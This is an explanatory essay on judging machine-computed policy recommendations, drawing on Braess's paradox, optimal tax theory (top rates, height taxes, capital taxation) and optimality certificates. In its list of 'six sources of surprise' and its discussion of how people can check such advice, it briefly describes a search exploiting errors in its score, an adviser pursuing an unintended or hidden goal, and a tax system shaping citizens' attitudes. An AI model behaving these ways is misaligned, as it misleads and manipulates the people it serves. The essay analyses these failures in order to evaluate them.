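# How to evaluate machine-generated policy recommendations that look wrong or abhorrent to people

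## What it means for a policy recommendation to look wrong

A machine-generated policy recommendation is a proposal for a tax, an interest rate, a road plan or some other public measure that a computer has selected by calculation from many alternatives. Economists and engineers have produced such proposals for decades. The more alternatives the computer compares, the more likely it is to select one that no official would have thought of or dared to suggest. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of this in 1954, writing that a machine that learns will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made" (quoted in Mökander and Schroeder, 2024, *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*).

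People who recoil from a recommendation may have spotted a real fault in it, or they may be mistaken. Evaluators need to find out which, preferably before anyone enacts the recommendation. Taxation is a good test case because its inputs and outputs are mostly sums of money, which suits a computer, but people's sense of a fair tax depends on much more than money.

### How a machine arrives at a recommendation

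The calculation has four parts. The objective is the quantity the machine must maximise, or minimise if it measures harm. The model represents how people and the economy respond to a policy. A constraint is a condition that every recommended policy must meet, even if a policy that breaks it would score better on the objective. The search is the procedure that goes through candidate policies, predicts the results of each with the model, scores those results with the objective and keeps the best.

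In tax design the objective is usually a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's wellbeing into one number. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two well-known ones. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight, and the Rawlsian function counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Suppose one tax schedule leaves two households with 20 and 100 units of wellbeing, and another leaves them with 40 and 60. The utilitarian function ranks the first schedule higher, by 120 to 100, and the Rawlsian function ranks the second higher, by 40 to 20, even though the model of the economy is the same. Korinek and Balwit also point out that a social welfare function presupposes a complete ranking of the options, which a society may not have, since majority votes can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Somebody therefore has to choose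 the objective, and people who dislike that choice will have grounds to dislike the resulting recommendations.

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a state that hands its tax policy to an AI system in order to reduce inequality. The objective could include the Gini index, which is zero when everyone has the same income and close to one when a single person has all of it. Policymakers also decide which taxes, rates, exemptions and credits the system may change. The system then uses reinforcement learning: it tries a policy on the population, observes how taxpayers react, and revises the policy to increase a numerical reward. Because the Gini index is also zero when everyone is equally destitute, Mökander and Schroeder add that the system would need a constraint against levelling down, perhaps a rule that protects the poorest.

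The number of possible policy packages grows quickly with the number of measures. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a search for packages of measures against harms from AI. For political manipulation alone, there are 31 measures that can each be included or left out, which gives 2³¹ possible packages, or just over two billion. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better-scoring packages, recombines them and repeats. It aims for several good packages because finding the best one would take too much computation. In such a case, "optimal" means the best package the search found.

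The AI Economist, a system that sets taxes in simulated economies, is a proof of concept whose developers, in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), do not endorse its policies for actual use, but central bankers have looked at computed advice for years. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, set out the version that staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare for the committee that sets interest rates. Its objective is a loss to minimise:

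L = Σ 0.99ᵗ [(π − 2)² + (u − n)² + (Δi)²]

Here π is inflation in quarter t, u is unemployment, n is the normal long-run rate of unemployment and Δi is the change in the interest rate from the previous quarter. The sum runs over twenty years. Because the terms are squared, missing a target by two points adds four times as much to the loss as missing it by one. The model is FRB/US, the Fed's simulation of the American economy, and the constraint is that the interest rate cannot go below a floor near zero. Yellen (2012) drew on a calculation of the same kind in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*, a speech she gave as the Fed's vice chair. According to a footnote to the speech, reprinted by ForexLive, staff first adjust the model until it reproduces a baseline forecast, and a search then finds the path of interest rates with the smallest loss.

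### Three complaints that people run together

A recommendation is counterintuitive if it clashes with what people believe about a policy's effects, such as advice to lower a tax rate in order to collect more revenue. It is abhorrent if it clashes with what people value, even if its predicted effects are correct. For example, a machine might recommend a higher tax rate for people who look after a sick parent, because they cannot move abroad to escape it. A recommendation is uninspectable if no person can follow its derivation step by step, as when a machine returns ten thousand interdependent tax rates and a log of several billion operations.

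Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, found that critics of machine-learning models, such as those that lenders use to score applicants, called the models opaque when they meant one of two things. Some meant that a model was inscrutable. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, uses Selbst and Barocas's definition of this term, which is that the rules behind a model's decisions are too complex and numerous to understand. Others meant that a model was "nonintuitive", so that a person could read the rules and still see no sense in them. An inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are.

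Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests the opposite of what one expected, and they were describing patterns that people have no intuitions about. Policy advice can be strange in either way. A tax cut that raises revenue contradicts a belief many people hold, whereas a rate of 31.7 per cent on one narrow class of income leaves people with no idea whether it is sensible.

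Neither remedy helps much with the abhorrent recommendation. The carers' tax is easy to describe and explain, and the explanation is what makes it repellent. Mökander and Schroeder make a related point about their imagined tax system, which reduces inequality exactly as citizens agreed it should, but sacrifices other things they care about, such as individual freedom, and treats them as subjects of a permanent experiment. Better engineering would not help, since the system has not malfunctioned. Mökander and Schroeder add that officials have always applied laws unevenly, which softens them, and that people who saw their existing rules pursued with full consistency might find that they were never comfortable with those rules.

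### A counterintuitive recommendation that anyone can check

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow down every driver. Braess's paradox is one of the clearest examples of what Jay Forrester, who built early computer models of cities, later called the "counterintuitive behavior of social systems".

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same finish each morning by one of two routes. Each route has one narrow road, which takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100, and one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, because if one route were quicker, some of them would switch to it. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

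Now the city builds a shortcut from the end of the first narrow road to the beginning of the second, with a travel time of effectively zero. The first driver to try it spends 20 minutes on each narrow road and arrives in about 40. Others follow, and once all 4,000 drivers use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. Nobody has a reason to go back, because a driver who returns alone to one of the old routes spends 40 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 85 in all, as HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem* also calculates. A computer that recommended closing the shortcut would be right, because every trip would then be 15 minutes shorter.

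The advice does depend on the number of drivers. The same arithmetic gives these times per trip:

| Drivers | Shortcut closed | Shortcut open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 6,000 | 75 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 10,000 | 95 minutes | 95 minutes |

The shortcut helps when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, and nobody uses it when there are more than 9,000. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) reports the same pattern for Braess's original example, in which adding a road raises travel time from 83 to 92 when demand is six vehicles per unit of time. The paradox occurs only if demand is between 2.58 and 8.89. So a planner who calculates correctly from a bad traffic count could close a useful road.

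Closing the road also doesn't quite minimize the average trip time. A controller who could assign drivers to routes would send 500 of the 4,000 through the shortcut, which would lower the average from 65 minutes to 64.7. Those 500 would take 45 minutes, but the other 3,500 would take 67.5, which is longer than the 65 they would take with the shortcut closed. Traffic analysis can't settle whether this is an improvement. It is one if only the average trip counts, but many of the 3,500 might disagree with that standard.

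The arithmetic shows that closing a road can help everyone, but it is harder to tell whether a particular closure will help on real roads. Nagurney and Nagurney list several cities where traffic improved after a closure. Stuttgart shut a new street after congestion worsened, New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and Seoul demolished a motorway. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reports that the result in Seoul surprised many transportation professionals, and describes a study of Boston that identified six possible closures that would cut delays. But Nagurney and Nagurney caution that researchers can seldom control demand or measure travel times well on real roads, and many of the cases come from the popular press. Some drivers may also have simply stayed at home after a closure.

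### Six sources of surprise

Braess's drivers would be wrong to object to the closure, because they would be mistaken about its effects. Such a mistake is one of six reasons a recommendation may look wrong.

1. People are mistaken about effects. The closed road is the model case.
2. People hold values they would revise on reflection. Korinek and Balwit cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed as a standard "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Many people once thought it natural that a wife's earnings belonged on her husband's tax return. A machine that recommended separate taxation would have offended them, and they might have come round.
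3. The objective omits something that matters. Mökander and Schroeder note that a system of the kind they describe puts no value on anything outside its objective and constraints. If privacy is in neither, the system will give up any amount of it for a slightly better score.
4. The model is wrong. Taxpayers may hide income that the model expects them to report, or the traffic count may be out by half.
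5. The search exploited an error in the score. Suppose a simulation leaves out the cost of collecting a tax. For most schedules the slip hardly matters. A search through two billion schedules will tend to turn up one where it matters enormously, perhaps a schedule of nine thousand tiny taxes, and rank it first.
6. The adviser serves another aim. Korinek and Balwit separate a system that pursues its operator's goals from one that pursues society's. A ministry could tune its tax program to win the next election and publish the results as welfare policy. A system may also end up with a goal that nobody chose, if its designers failed to convey the one they had in mind.

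Several of these can apply to one recommendation, and people can't tell which ones do from their first reaction. Take the Fed's calculation, for example. In September 2012, with American unemployment near 8 per cent, policymakers projected that the interest rate would stay near zero until early 2015. The computed path kept it there three quarters longer and then, by design, let inflation rise above the 2 per cent target for a time. This looks reckless to someone who thinks a central bank's job is to fight inflation.

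A person who calls the recommendation reckless may be mistaken about its effects. A promise of low rates later brings down long-term rates now, which speeds up the recovery. But Brayton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on assuming that investors, firms and workers understand the promise and believe it, even though policymakers in 2016 would be tempted to break it. The result also depends on the objective. Putting ten times the weight on unemployment delays the first rate rise by another three quarters. And when the staff repeated the exercise with the 2014 version of the model and the 2014 outlook, the computed path raised rates earlier than the policymakers' projections did, and the planned overshoot of inflation disappeared. The impression of recklessness is therefore equally consistent with an observer's mistake about effects, a model that assumes too much public trust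 in the promise, and an objective that weights its goals badly.

Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition can catch obviously bad cases, but it fails on the cases that make machine learning worth using, which they call "true patterns that exceed human imagination". These patterns look odd to people, rather than right or wrong.

Other evidence does better, though each kind can separate only some of the six sources. A second team that rebuilds the calculation with its own code may find an error in the score, but if the objective is incomplete, the team will reproduce that flaw. A trial in a few towns can test the model's predictions, but not whether the townspeople ought to welcome the outcome. Knowing who chose the objective and who gains from the result helps in judging the adviser's aim, although a self-interested adviser may still be right about the economy. Asking people again, once they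 have had time and information, can show whether their objection rested on a forecast or on a value they mean to keep. But a change of mind may not come from reflection. Mökander and Schroeder imagine a tax system that learns taxpayers' attitudes in order to shape them, so citizens who come to approve of it may have thought the matter over, or the system may have changed their attitudes without such thought.

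## Tax theory that already gives unwelcome answers

Economists derived strange tax recommendations long before computers could search for them. Mankiw and Weinzierl (2010), in *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, calculated that a tall American earning $50,000 should pay $4,500 more in tax than a short one with the same income. Other economists concluded that a country's highest earner should pay no tax on their last dollar of income, and that even a government that cares only about workers should eventually stop taxing capital. Anyone with the training could follow all the mathematics behind these recommendations, so these cases show how well experts can tell a surprising truth from a mistake when they can inspect the full reasoning.

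### The problem that Mirrlees posed

In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out that if people had the same tastes, a utilitarian government that knew everyone's abilities would make after-tax incomes equal, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. William Vickrey in 1945 and James Mirrlees in 1971 identified the practical obstacle, which is that the tax office can see what people earn but not what they could earn. A surgeon who works one day a week may report the same income as a cleaner who works six.

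Suppose one person can earn $10 an hour and another $30. A government that knew their wages might ask the first to work 20 hours a week and the second 50, pool the $1,700 they earn, and give each $850. But if the government knows only their incomes, the $30 worker can stop after 6 hours and 40 minutes, when he has earned the same $200 as the $10 worker, and still collect $850. Together they would then earn only $400, which is not enough to cover the $1,700 the government owes them.

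Mirrlees asked which tax schedule is best when people can do this. In the notation that Mankiw and Weinzierl use, leaving out height for now, the government chooses an income y and an amount of spending c for each type of worker, so as to

maximise Σ πᵢ u(cᵢ, yᵢ/wᵢ)

subject to Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ) ≥ 0

and u(cᵢ, yᵢ/wᵢ) ≥ u(cⱼ, yⱼ/wᵢ) for every i and j.

Here wᵢ is the hourly wage of type i, πᵢ is that type's share of the population, and yᵢ/wᵢ is the number of hours the worker needs to earn yᵢ. Wellbeing, u, rises with spending and falls with hours. The top line, the objective, adds up everyone's wellbeing. The budget constraint below it requires taxes to cover subsidies. The last line, the incentive constraint, requires that nobody prefers the income and spending intended for somebody else. The plan to pool everything breaks this constraint because the $30 worker prefers the $10 worker's deal.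 To satisfy it, the government must let the better-paid worker keep more or make life on a low income less comfortable. The tax schedule is the gap between y and c at each income.

### The tax rate on the highest incomes

For very high incomes, the solution reduces to a short formula, which Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, use it to recommend an actual rate for the United States:

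t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

The result, t, is the marginal tax rate in the top bracket, or the share of the next dollar that the government takes. The weight g is the value society places on an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with a dollar of government revenue. The elasticity e is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of the next dollar that the earner keeps rises by one per cent. The parameter a measures how quickly incomes thin out at the top, and equals the average income in the bracket divided by the gap between that average and the bracket's threshold. For the richest one per cent of American taxpayers, the threshold was about $400,000 and the average income was about $1.2 million, so a was 1.2/0.8, or 1.5.

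The formula balances a gain against a loss. If the government raises the top rate by one point, the average top earner pays the extra point on $800,000, or $8,000 more. But top earners also keep less of each extra dollar, and so they report less income. Suppose e is 0.25 and the rate starts at 42.5 per cent, the American top rate in 2011 with all taxes combined. The average top income then falls by about $5,200, which costs the government about $2,200 in tax, so the increase is worth making. The loss grows as the rate climbs. At 72.7 per cent, one more point lowers the average income by $11,000 and costs $8,000 in tax, which cancels the gain. The best top rate is therefore about 73 per cent if extra dollars for top earners count for nothing (g = 0). Larger elasticities give lower rates:

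| Elasticity e | Best top rate with g = 0 and a = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 40% |

Setting g to zero makes little difference to a utilitarian, though it sounds harsh. Under a common assumption about wellbeing, Diamond and Saez calculate that a dollar is worth only 3.9 per cent as much to someone with the average income of the top one per cent as to the median family. Using that value of g instead of zero lowers the best rate by about one percentage point. Defending the actual rate of 42.5 per cent with an elasticity of 0.25 requires setting g at 0.72.

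A person who finds 73 per cent outrageous can therefore say which number they dispute. The elasticity is the most doubtful. Diamond and Saez cite one study that put it at 0.57 for taxable income and 0.17 for income before deductions, which gives best rates of 54 and 80 per cent. They attribute much of the measured reaction to tax avoidance, which the government can reduce by closing loopholes. A rate of 54 per cent might then be right under one tax code and too low under another with fewer loopholes. Someone may also object to the objective itself because they believe that high earners are entitled to what they earn, and no estimate of e can resolve that objection.

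The formula has since become a benchmark for tax schedules that machines design in simulated economies. It also leads to a conclusion that looks like the opposite of a 73 per cent tax.

### Zero for the single highest earner

Efraim Sadka in 1976 and Jesus Seade in 1977 showed that the marginal rate on the highest earner should be zero, even if the government cares a great deal about equality. Suppose the highest income in the country is $10 million and the government taxes anything above it at 50 per cent. This tax collects nothing, because nobody has any income above $10 million. If the government abolished it, the highest earner might work a little more and would be better off, while nobody else would lose. In the formula, as the threshold approaches the highest income, the average income above the threshold approaches the threshold itself, so a grows without limit and t falls to zero.

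Diamond and Saez show that tax rates should not decline as incomes approach the top, because nearly all of the theoretical fall in the best rate occurs between the second-highest earner and the highest. If the second-highest earns half as much as the highest, *a* is still only 2 just above that income. In 2007 the 400 highest-income American taxpayers started at $138.8 million and averaged $344.8 million, which gives an *a* of about 1.67. With an elasticity of 0.25, the best rate even within this group is about 70 per cent. Governments also set tax rates without knowing how high the highest income will be, and if top incomes are random draws from the usual distribution, the ordinary formula still applies.

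The zero rate does appear in computed schedules. Mankiw and Weinzierl's program sorted workers into 18 wage groups, the highest earning $81.52 an hour. It gave tall men in the second-highest group a marginal rate of 26 per cent and those in the highest group a rate of zero. The top rate is zero because the list of wages stops there, and adding one better-paid man to the data would have moved the zero to him. An official who saw only this table might mistake the zero for a finding about exceptional talent.

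Diamond and Saez would base policy on a theoretical result only if it passes three tests. The mechanism behind it has to matter in practice, the result has to survive reasonable changes in the assumptions, and the policy has to be socially acceptable and simple enough to run. The zero top rate result is correct, but it fails the first test because it applies to only one taxpayer.

### A tax on height

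Mirrlees assumed that the government can observe only income. Real tax offices know much more, and many already adjust a person's tax for marriage, children or disability. Economists call such characteristics tags, after a 1978 paper by George Akerlof. A good tag is related to earning power and hard to fake, and height meets both conditions.

Mankiw and Weinzierl used data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large American survey. They limited their sample to 1,738 white men who were in their thirties and working full-time in 1996, so that height would not stand in for sex, race or age. The tall men earned 16 per cent more per hour than the short men, or about 2 per cent more per inch.

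Mankiw and Weinzierl then solved Mirrlees's problem with a separate tax schedule for each of three height groups. The only change is in the incentive constraint. A tall man can still work less and pass for a tall man of lower ability, but he cannot pass for a short man. The government can therefore take a fixed sum from every tall man without reducing what he gains by working an extra hour. It moves money towards the short men, who are poorer on average, until raising another dollar costs the same amount of wellbeing in every group. The program produced these taxes:

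| | Short (69 inches or less) | Medium (70–72 inches) | Tall (73 inches or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the sample | 533 | 778 | 427 |
| Average hourly wage | $14.84 | $16.74 | $17.28 |
| Tax on an income of $50,000 | $1,411 | $5,444 | $5,976 |
| Tax on an income of $100,000 | $31,035 | $34,134 | $35,154 |
| Average net tax, as a share of the group's income | −13.4% | 3.8% | 7.1% |

Under the height tax, a tall person earning $50,000 would pay $4,565 more than a short person with the same income, a figure Mankiw and Weinzierl round to $4,500. They estimate that, compared with the best tax that ignores height, the height tax would have been worth about $24 billion to the United States in 2008, or 0.19 per cent of national income.

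The model doesn't seem to be at fault. When Mankiw and Weinzierl varied the elasticity from 0.2 to 3, the transfer to short men ranged from 11 to 32 per cent of their average income. The result also doesn't depend on why tall men earn more, because the calculation needs only the correlation between height and wages. Some researchers credit the confidence that boys gain from being tall at 16, while others point to early nutrition and care, which affect both height and cognitive ability. The calculation does ignore the possibility that parents would feed their children less to reduce the children's future tax, but few people who laugh at a height tax object for that reason.

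The effects on individuals are easier to dislike. Some badly paid tall men would subsidise well-paid short men. Tall men as a group would end up with less wellbeing than short men, although they earn more. Mirrlees noticed that more able people typically end up worse off when the government can observe ability, because it asks people who produce more per hour to work more.

Mankiw and Weinzierl argue that readers must either support a tax on height or reject the utilitarian objective, or at least change it substantially. Some might object that a height tax would lead to more intrusive taxes, but tax offices already ask about marriages and disabilities. Others would appeal to horizontal equity, the widely held principle that the government should treat equals equally. The economist Louis Kaplow has questioned why society should give up large gains for its average member to protect equal treatment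 within an arbitrarily defined group. Libertarians can easily reject the height tax because they reject all redistribution, but they would also have to give up progressive income tax.

Mankiw and Weinzierl also tried to identify what people dislike about the tax. They looked for a height tax that would leave nobody worse off and found a very small one, which takes an average of $4.15 a year from medium men and gives $2.90 to short men and $2.37 to tall men. They suspect that most people would accept a larger tax of this kind if one existed. If they are right, people object to making tall men poorer for the benefit of short men, and wouldn't mind the use of height to set taxes. They were only guessing, but researchers have since surveyed the public about height taxes.

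Diamond and Saez reject the height tax in one sentence, calling it "obviously not socially acceptable" because it violates ideas of equal treatment that basic models leave out. They are probably right about the height tax, but rejecting it doesn't change the objective that produced it. Maximizing the same objective would also justify many small tags that nobody finds ridiculous, and a computer with access to tax records could identify them.

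### Changing the objective

Some economists would therefore rather fix the objective than reject its results one at a time. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) drops the social welfare function and starts with a weight for each person, which is the value society places on giving that person one more dollar. To judge a small tax reform that leaves the budget unchanged, it multiplies each person's gain or loss in dollars by their weight and adds up the results. A tax system is optimal if no such reform has a positive total. The formulas for tax rates keep the same form, but g is now specified directly instead of being derived from a social welfare function.

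A utilitarian's weights depend only on how much good a dollar does. Saez and Stantcheva let the weights depend on other things too, such as whether people come from a disadvantaged family or would have worked if there were no benefits. For tags, they suggest that unequal treatment of equals is acceptable only if it benefits the group it discriminates against. The $4,500 height tax fails this test, but a height tax that helped everyone could pass it. This agrees with Mankiw and Weinzierl's guess about public opinion. Weinzierl later proposed an objective that combines total wellbeing with the older idea that taxes should impose an equal sacrifice on everyone.

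It is fair to suspect that such objectives are designed to give the answers people want. Saez and Stantcheva (2014), in slides with the same title, begin with a list of things that matter in tax practice but that the usual objective cannot capture, including resistance to tagging. So the new objective was a response to unwelcome answers. This alone doesn't discredit it, since scientists also revise theories that make bad predictions. It should be judged by whether it has consequences beyond the cases that prompted it. The rule about unequal treatment does, because it applies to every tag, including genes, which Mankiw and Weinzierl mention as a possible ideal tag for the future.

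But somebody still has to decide who counts as equal. Few people object to tax relief for disabled workers, although it treats two people on the same income differently. Saez and Stantcheva can defend it because their weights can take into account that a disability makes work harder. Similarly, if early nutrition explains the lower wages of short men, many of them had a worse start in life. Saez and Stantcheva show that their weights can also express a principle of equal opportunity, which favours people who reached the same income from a disadvantaged background. This principle gives some support to a height tax. The same method can therefore be used to argue for or against the tax, depending on which weights one chooses.

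Giving up the social welfare function also creates technical problems. Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method evaluates only small changes, so it cannot rank two tax systems that no small reform can improve. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, raises the more serious objection that the method's comparisons conflict with one another. If so, a machine that searches by repeatedly moving to the better-ranked tax schedule may keep returning to schedules it has already rejected.

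Generalised weights are best understood as a way to write a moral principle into a tax calculation, and they don't supply a reason to accept it. Saez and Stantcheva say that they take society's preferences as given, so weights that matched public opinion a century ago would have put a wife's earnings on her husband's tax return. An official who changes an objective after a shocking recommendation should at least write down the new principle in general terms and find out what else it recommends, including anything the official would find unwelcome.

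### Zero tax on capital

The height tax follows from its assumptions, whether or not one accepts them. Economists believed for about three decades that another startling result also followed from its assumptions, but they were wrong in important cases.

In 1985 Kenneth Judd described an economy in which workers spend everything they receive and capitalists live on the returns to their savings. The government taxes those returns and gives the money to the workers. Judd concluded that the tax on capital should fall to zero in the long run, even if the government cares only about the workers. In 1986 Christophe Chamley reached the same conclusion for an economy of identical households, in which the government can borrow and cannot tax more than 100 per cent of the return on capital.

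Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, recall that this result surprised economists, who kept proposing explanations without settling on one. A popular explanation was that the effect of the tax compounds. Diamond and Saez give the example of savings that earn 5 per cent a year, with the return taxed at 30 per cent. The saver has 13.4 per cent less after 10 years than without the tax, and 43.8 per cent less after 40 years, so a permanent tax on capital penalises spending more the later it happens. The result became a standard lesson for policymakers. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, writes that Judd's version had substantial influence in academic and policy circles.

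Judd's proof is short. Let R* be what a dollar of capital grows to in a year before tax, R what it grows to after tax, and β the value people place on wellbeing next year compared with this year. Suppose the economy eventually settles down, with capital and everyone's spending constant and above zero. Capitalists keep their spending constant only if R = 1/β. The government's calculation, once it has settled down too, requires R* = 1/β. The returns before and after tax are therefore equal, so the tax on capital is zero.

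The theorem's weak point is that Judd assumed, without proving it, that the economy settles down in this way under the best policy. Straub and Werning remark that this assumption is so close to the conclusion that one may wonder whether the theorem shows anything. In *Positive Long Run Capital Taxation*, a set of slides discussing an early version of their paper, Iovino (2015) explains that the result holds if certain quantities converge, but that some of them don't.

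Whether they converge depends on how savers react to news about future taxes. Suppose the government announces a higher tax on capital in twenty years. Savers may spend more now, because saving has become less rewarding, or save more to make up for what they will lose. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution measures how readily people shift spending between years when the return on saving changes. If it is below one, savers respond by saving more. The extra capital raises wages until the tax arrives, so a government that cares about workers gains by promising ever higher taxes later. In Straub and Werning's example with an elasticity of 0.8, capital shrinks to its lowest sustainable level over about 200 years and the annual tax on wealth ends up at about 85 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, the tax goes to zero, but this may take centuries. Straub and Werning add that economists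 widely consider a value below one more plausible.

Chamley's mistake is even more relevant to judging strange recommendations. He had to rule out the possibility that the government should keep the capital tax at its upper limit forever. He argued that if it did, the value of an extra unit of consumption would grow to infinity, "which is absurd". This happens when consumption shrinks towards nothing, which is unpleasant, but Straub and Werning proved that it can be optimal in Chamley's model. If the elasticity is below one and the government has enough debt, it should tax capital at the limit forever, even when it could pay its debts without doing so. Chamley had dismissed the correct answer because it looked wrong, and his colleagues then accepted his incorrect result even though it had looked wrong to them.

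An early warning came in 1999, when Kevin Lansing found a version of Judd's economy, with an elasticity of exactly one, in which the long-run capital tax is positive. He described it as a special case that any small change in the elasticity would remove, and later researchers agreed. In 2011 Diamond and Saez advised governments to tax capital. They objected that the zero-tax result requires families to plan rationally across endless generations, and that the best long-run tax is generally not zero in models where people have ordinary lifespans and leave no bequests. By checking whether the result held under different assumptions, they avoided relying on an error they had not noticed.

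The correction gives only limited support to people who always wanted to tax capital. The zero result still holds in some versions of Chamley's model, for example if the limit on the tax applies only at the start. And when the elasticity is below one in Judd's economy, the best policy for a government that cares only about workers drives the workers' own consumption towards zero in the distant future. Few people would want to follow that advice, even though the mathematics is now right. In Straub and Werning's example, the discount factor β is 0.95, so a unit of wellbeing 200 years from now counts for less than one 28,000th of a unit today, and the workers' eventual destitution barely affects the objective.

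The flaw survived even though the proofs were short and public, and many capable economists read, taught and extended them. An economist who repeated Judd's derivation would have obtained the same answer, because the theorem is true for an economy that settles into a steady state. Each intuitive explanation made matters worse by giving people another reason to believe a conclusion that nobody had established. Computing the whole path of the tax from the first year, as Straub and Werning did, would have been a more useful check than assuming where it ends. Marking every assumption about the policy's outcome, as opposed to people's tastes or the technology, would also have helped. A program that verifies proofs step by step would have stopped at the case Chamley dismissed as "absurd", because nothing earlier in the proof rules it out. But it would have accepted Judd's theorem with the steady-state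 condition attached, and economists could still have forgotten that condition when they gave advice.

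## When a calculation too large to follow can still be checked

Economists missed the flaw in the argument for a zero tax on capital for decades, although the proofs were short enough to read in an afternoon. A machine that compares billions of tax schedules leaves a record too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People may still be able to check its result, because confirming an answer can take far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. The pair is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm a result without repeating the calculation.

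It is harder to certify that a policy is the best one, because that is a claim about every policy the machine rejected. Even so, a short certificate exists for some problems.

### A proof that nothing scores higher

Suppose a government wants to divide money between wage subsidies and job training. Let x be the billions it spends on subsidies and y the billions it spends on training. The model predicts 3 units of benefit from each billion of subsidies and 2 from each billion of training. The budget is 4 billion, training needs three times as many caseworkers per billion, and the law caps subsidies at 3 billion:

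maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4 (budget)

x + 3y ≤ 6 (caseworkers)

x ≤ 3 (legal cap)

x, y ≥ 0

The machine recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which meets every limit and scores 11. An official can check that no other split does better without trying thousands of them. Doubling the budget limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the legal cap, x ≤ 3, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is the objective, so no permitted split can score more than 11.

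The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each limit. It exists because the problem is a linear program, in which the objective and the constraints only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add them up. Every linear program with a best solution has such a certificate, a theorem known as strong duality. In general, if the problem is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the certificate is a list of multipliers p, none of them negative, with pA ≥ c. Then for every permitted x,

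c·x ≤ pAx ≤ p·b,

and the recommended policy is optimal if its score equals p·b. A program with a million constraints needs a million multipliers, which is too many to read. But a sceptic can write a few lines of code to do the multiplication, and needn't know how the machine found either the policy or the multipliers.

The multipliers also help when the data are in doubt. The caseworker limit has a multiplier of zero, so hiring more caseworkers couldn't raise the best score above 11. If the budget fell from 4 to 3, the ceiling would fall to 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. Poor multipliers still give some information. For example, multiplying the budget constraint by 3 shows that no split can score more than 12, which is enough to prove that the machine's policy is within one unit of the best.

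### Problems without short certificates

Tax design is usually a two-level problem, because the government chooses a schedule and each taxpayer then chooses the response that suits them. Suppose a company owner earns $100,000 and can take it as wages or as dividends. The government taxes dividends at 20 per cent, and switching to them costs her $10,000 in fees, so she would keep $70,000. With a wage tax of 29 per cent, she keeps $71,000 by taking wages, and the government collects $29,000. At 31 per cent, she would keep only $69,000 from wages, so she switches to dividends and the government collects $20,000.

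For one owner and one rate, an official can try every rate. But a million owners with different fees will switch at different points, and a proof that no schedule does better has to cover their responses to every schedule. No known type of short certificate works for all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The owner's case is also non-convex. In a convex problem, such as a linear program, a policy that no small change can improve is the best possible. Here, the government collects $20,000 from her at a wage tax of 50 per cent, and would collect the same at 45 or 55 per cent. No small change helps, but a cut to 29 per cent would raise $29,000. An evaluator who tests a recommended schedule by moving each rate slightly up and down could therefore approve a bad one.

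Simulations in which the taxpayers are learning programs are even harder to check. A tax schedule gets its score only after the programs have gone through many rounds of trial and error, and no formula connects that score to the scores of other schedules. A checker can rerun the winning schedule, but that doesn't show how schedules the search never tried would have scored.

Solving an easier problem sometimes gives an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. The owner can keep $70,000 by switching and will never accept less, so no wage tax can collect more than $30,000 from her. Adding up these limits for a million owners gives a limit on total revenue. That limit may be far above anything achievable, because each owner's limit may require a different tax rate. But if the machine's proposed tax raises close to that amount, no other wage tax can raise much more.

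### Best in the model

A certificate proves only that a policy is best under the model and objective the machine received. Suppose employers respond to the wage subsidies by cutting pay, so that a billion in subsidies produces half a unit of benefit instead of 3. The recommended split then produces 3.5 units, while spending 2 billion on training and nothing on subsidies produces 4. The certificate remains valid because it proves only that the split maximizes 3x + 2y.

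A certificate shows that the machine did not miss a better-scoring policy, but it doesn't address most of the six sources of surprise. If the search exploited an error in the score, the certificate makes the policy look better than it is. For example, if a schedule of nine thousand tiny taxes scores highest because the simulation leaves out collection costs, the certificate would prove only that no other schedule scores higher in that simulation.

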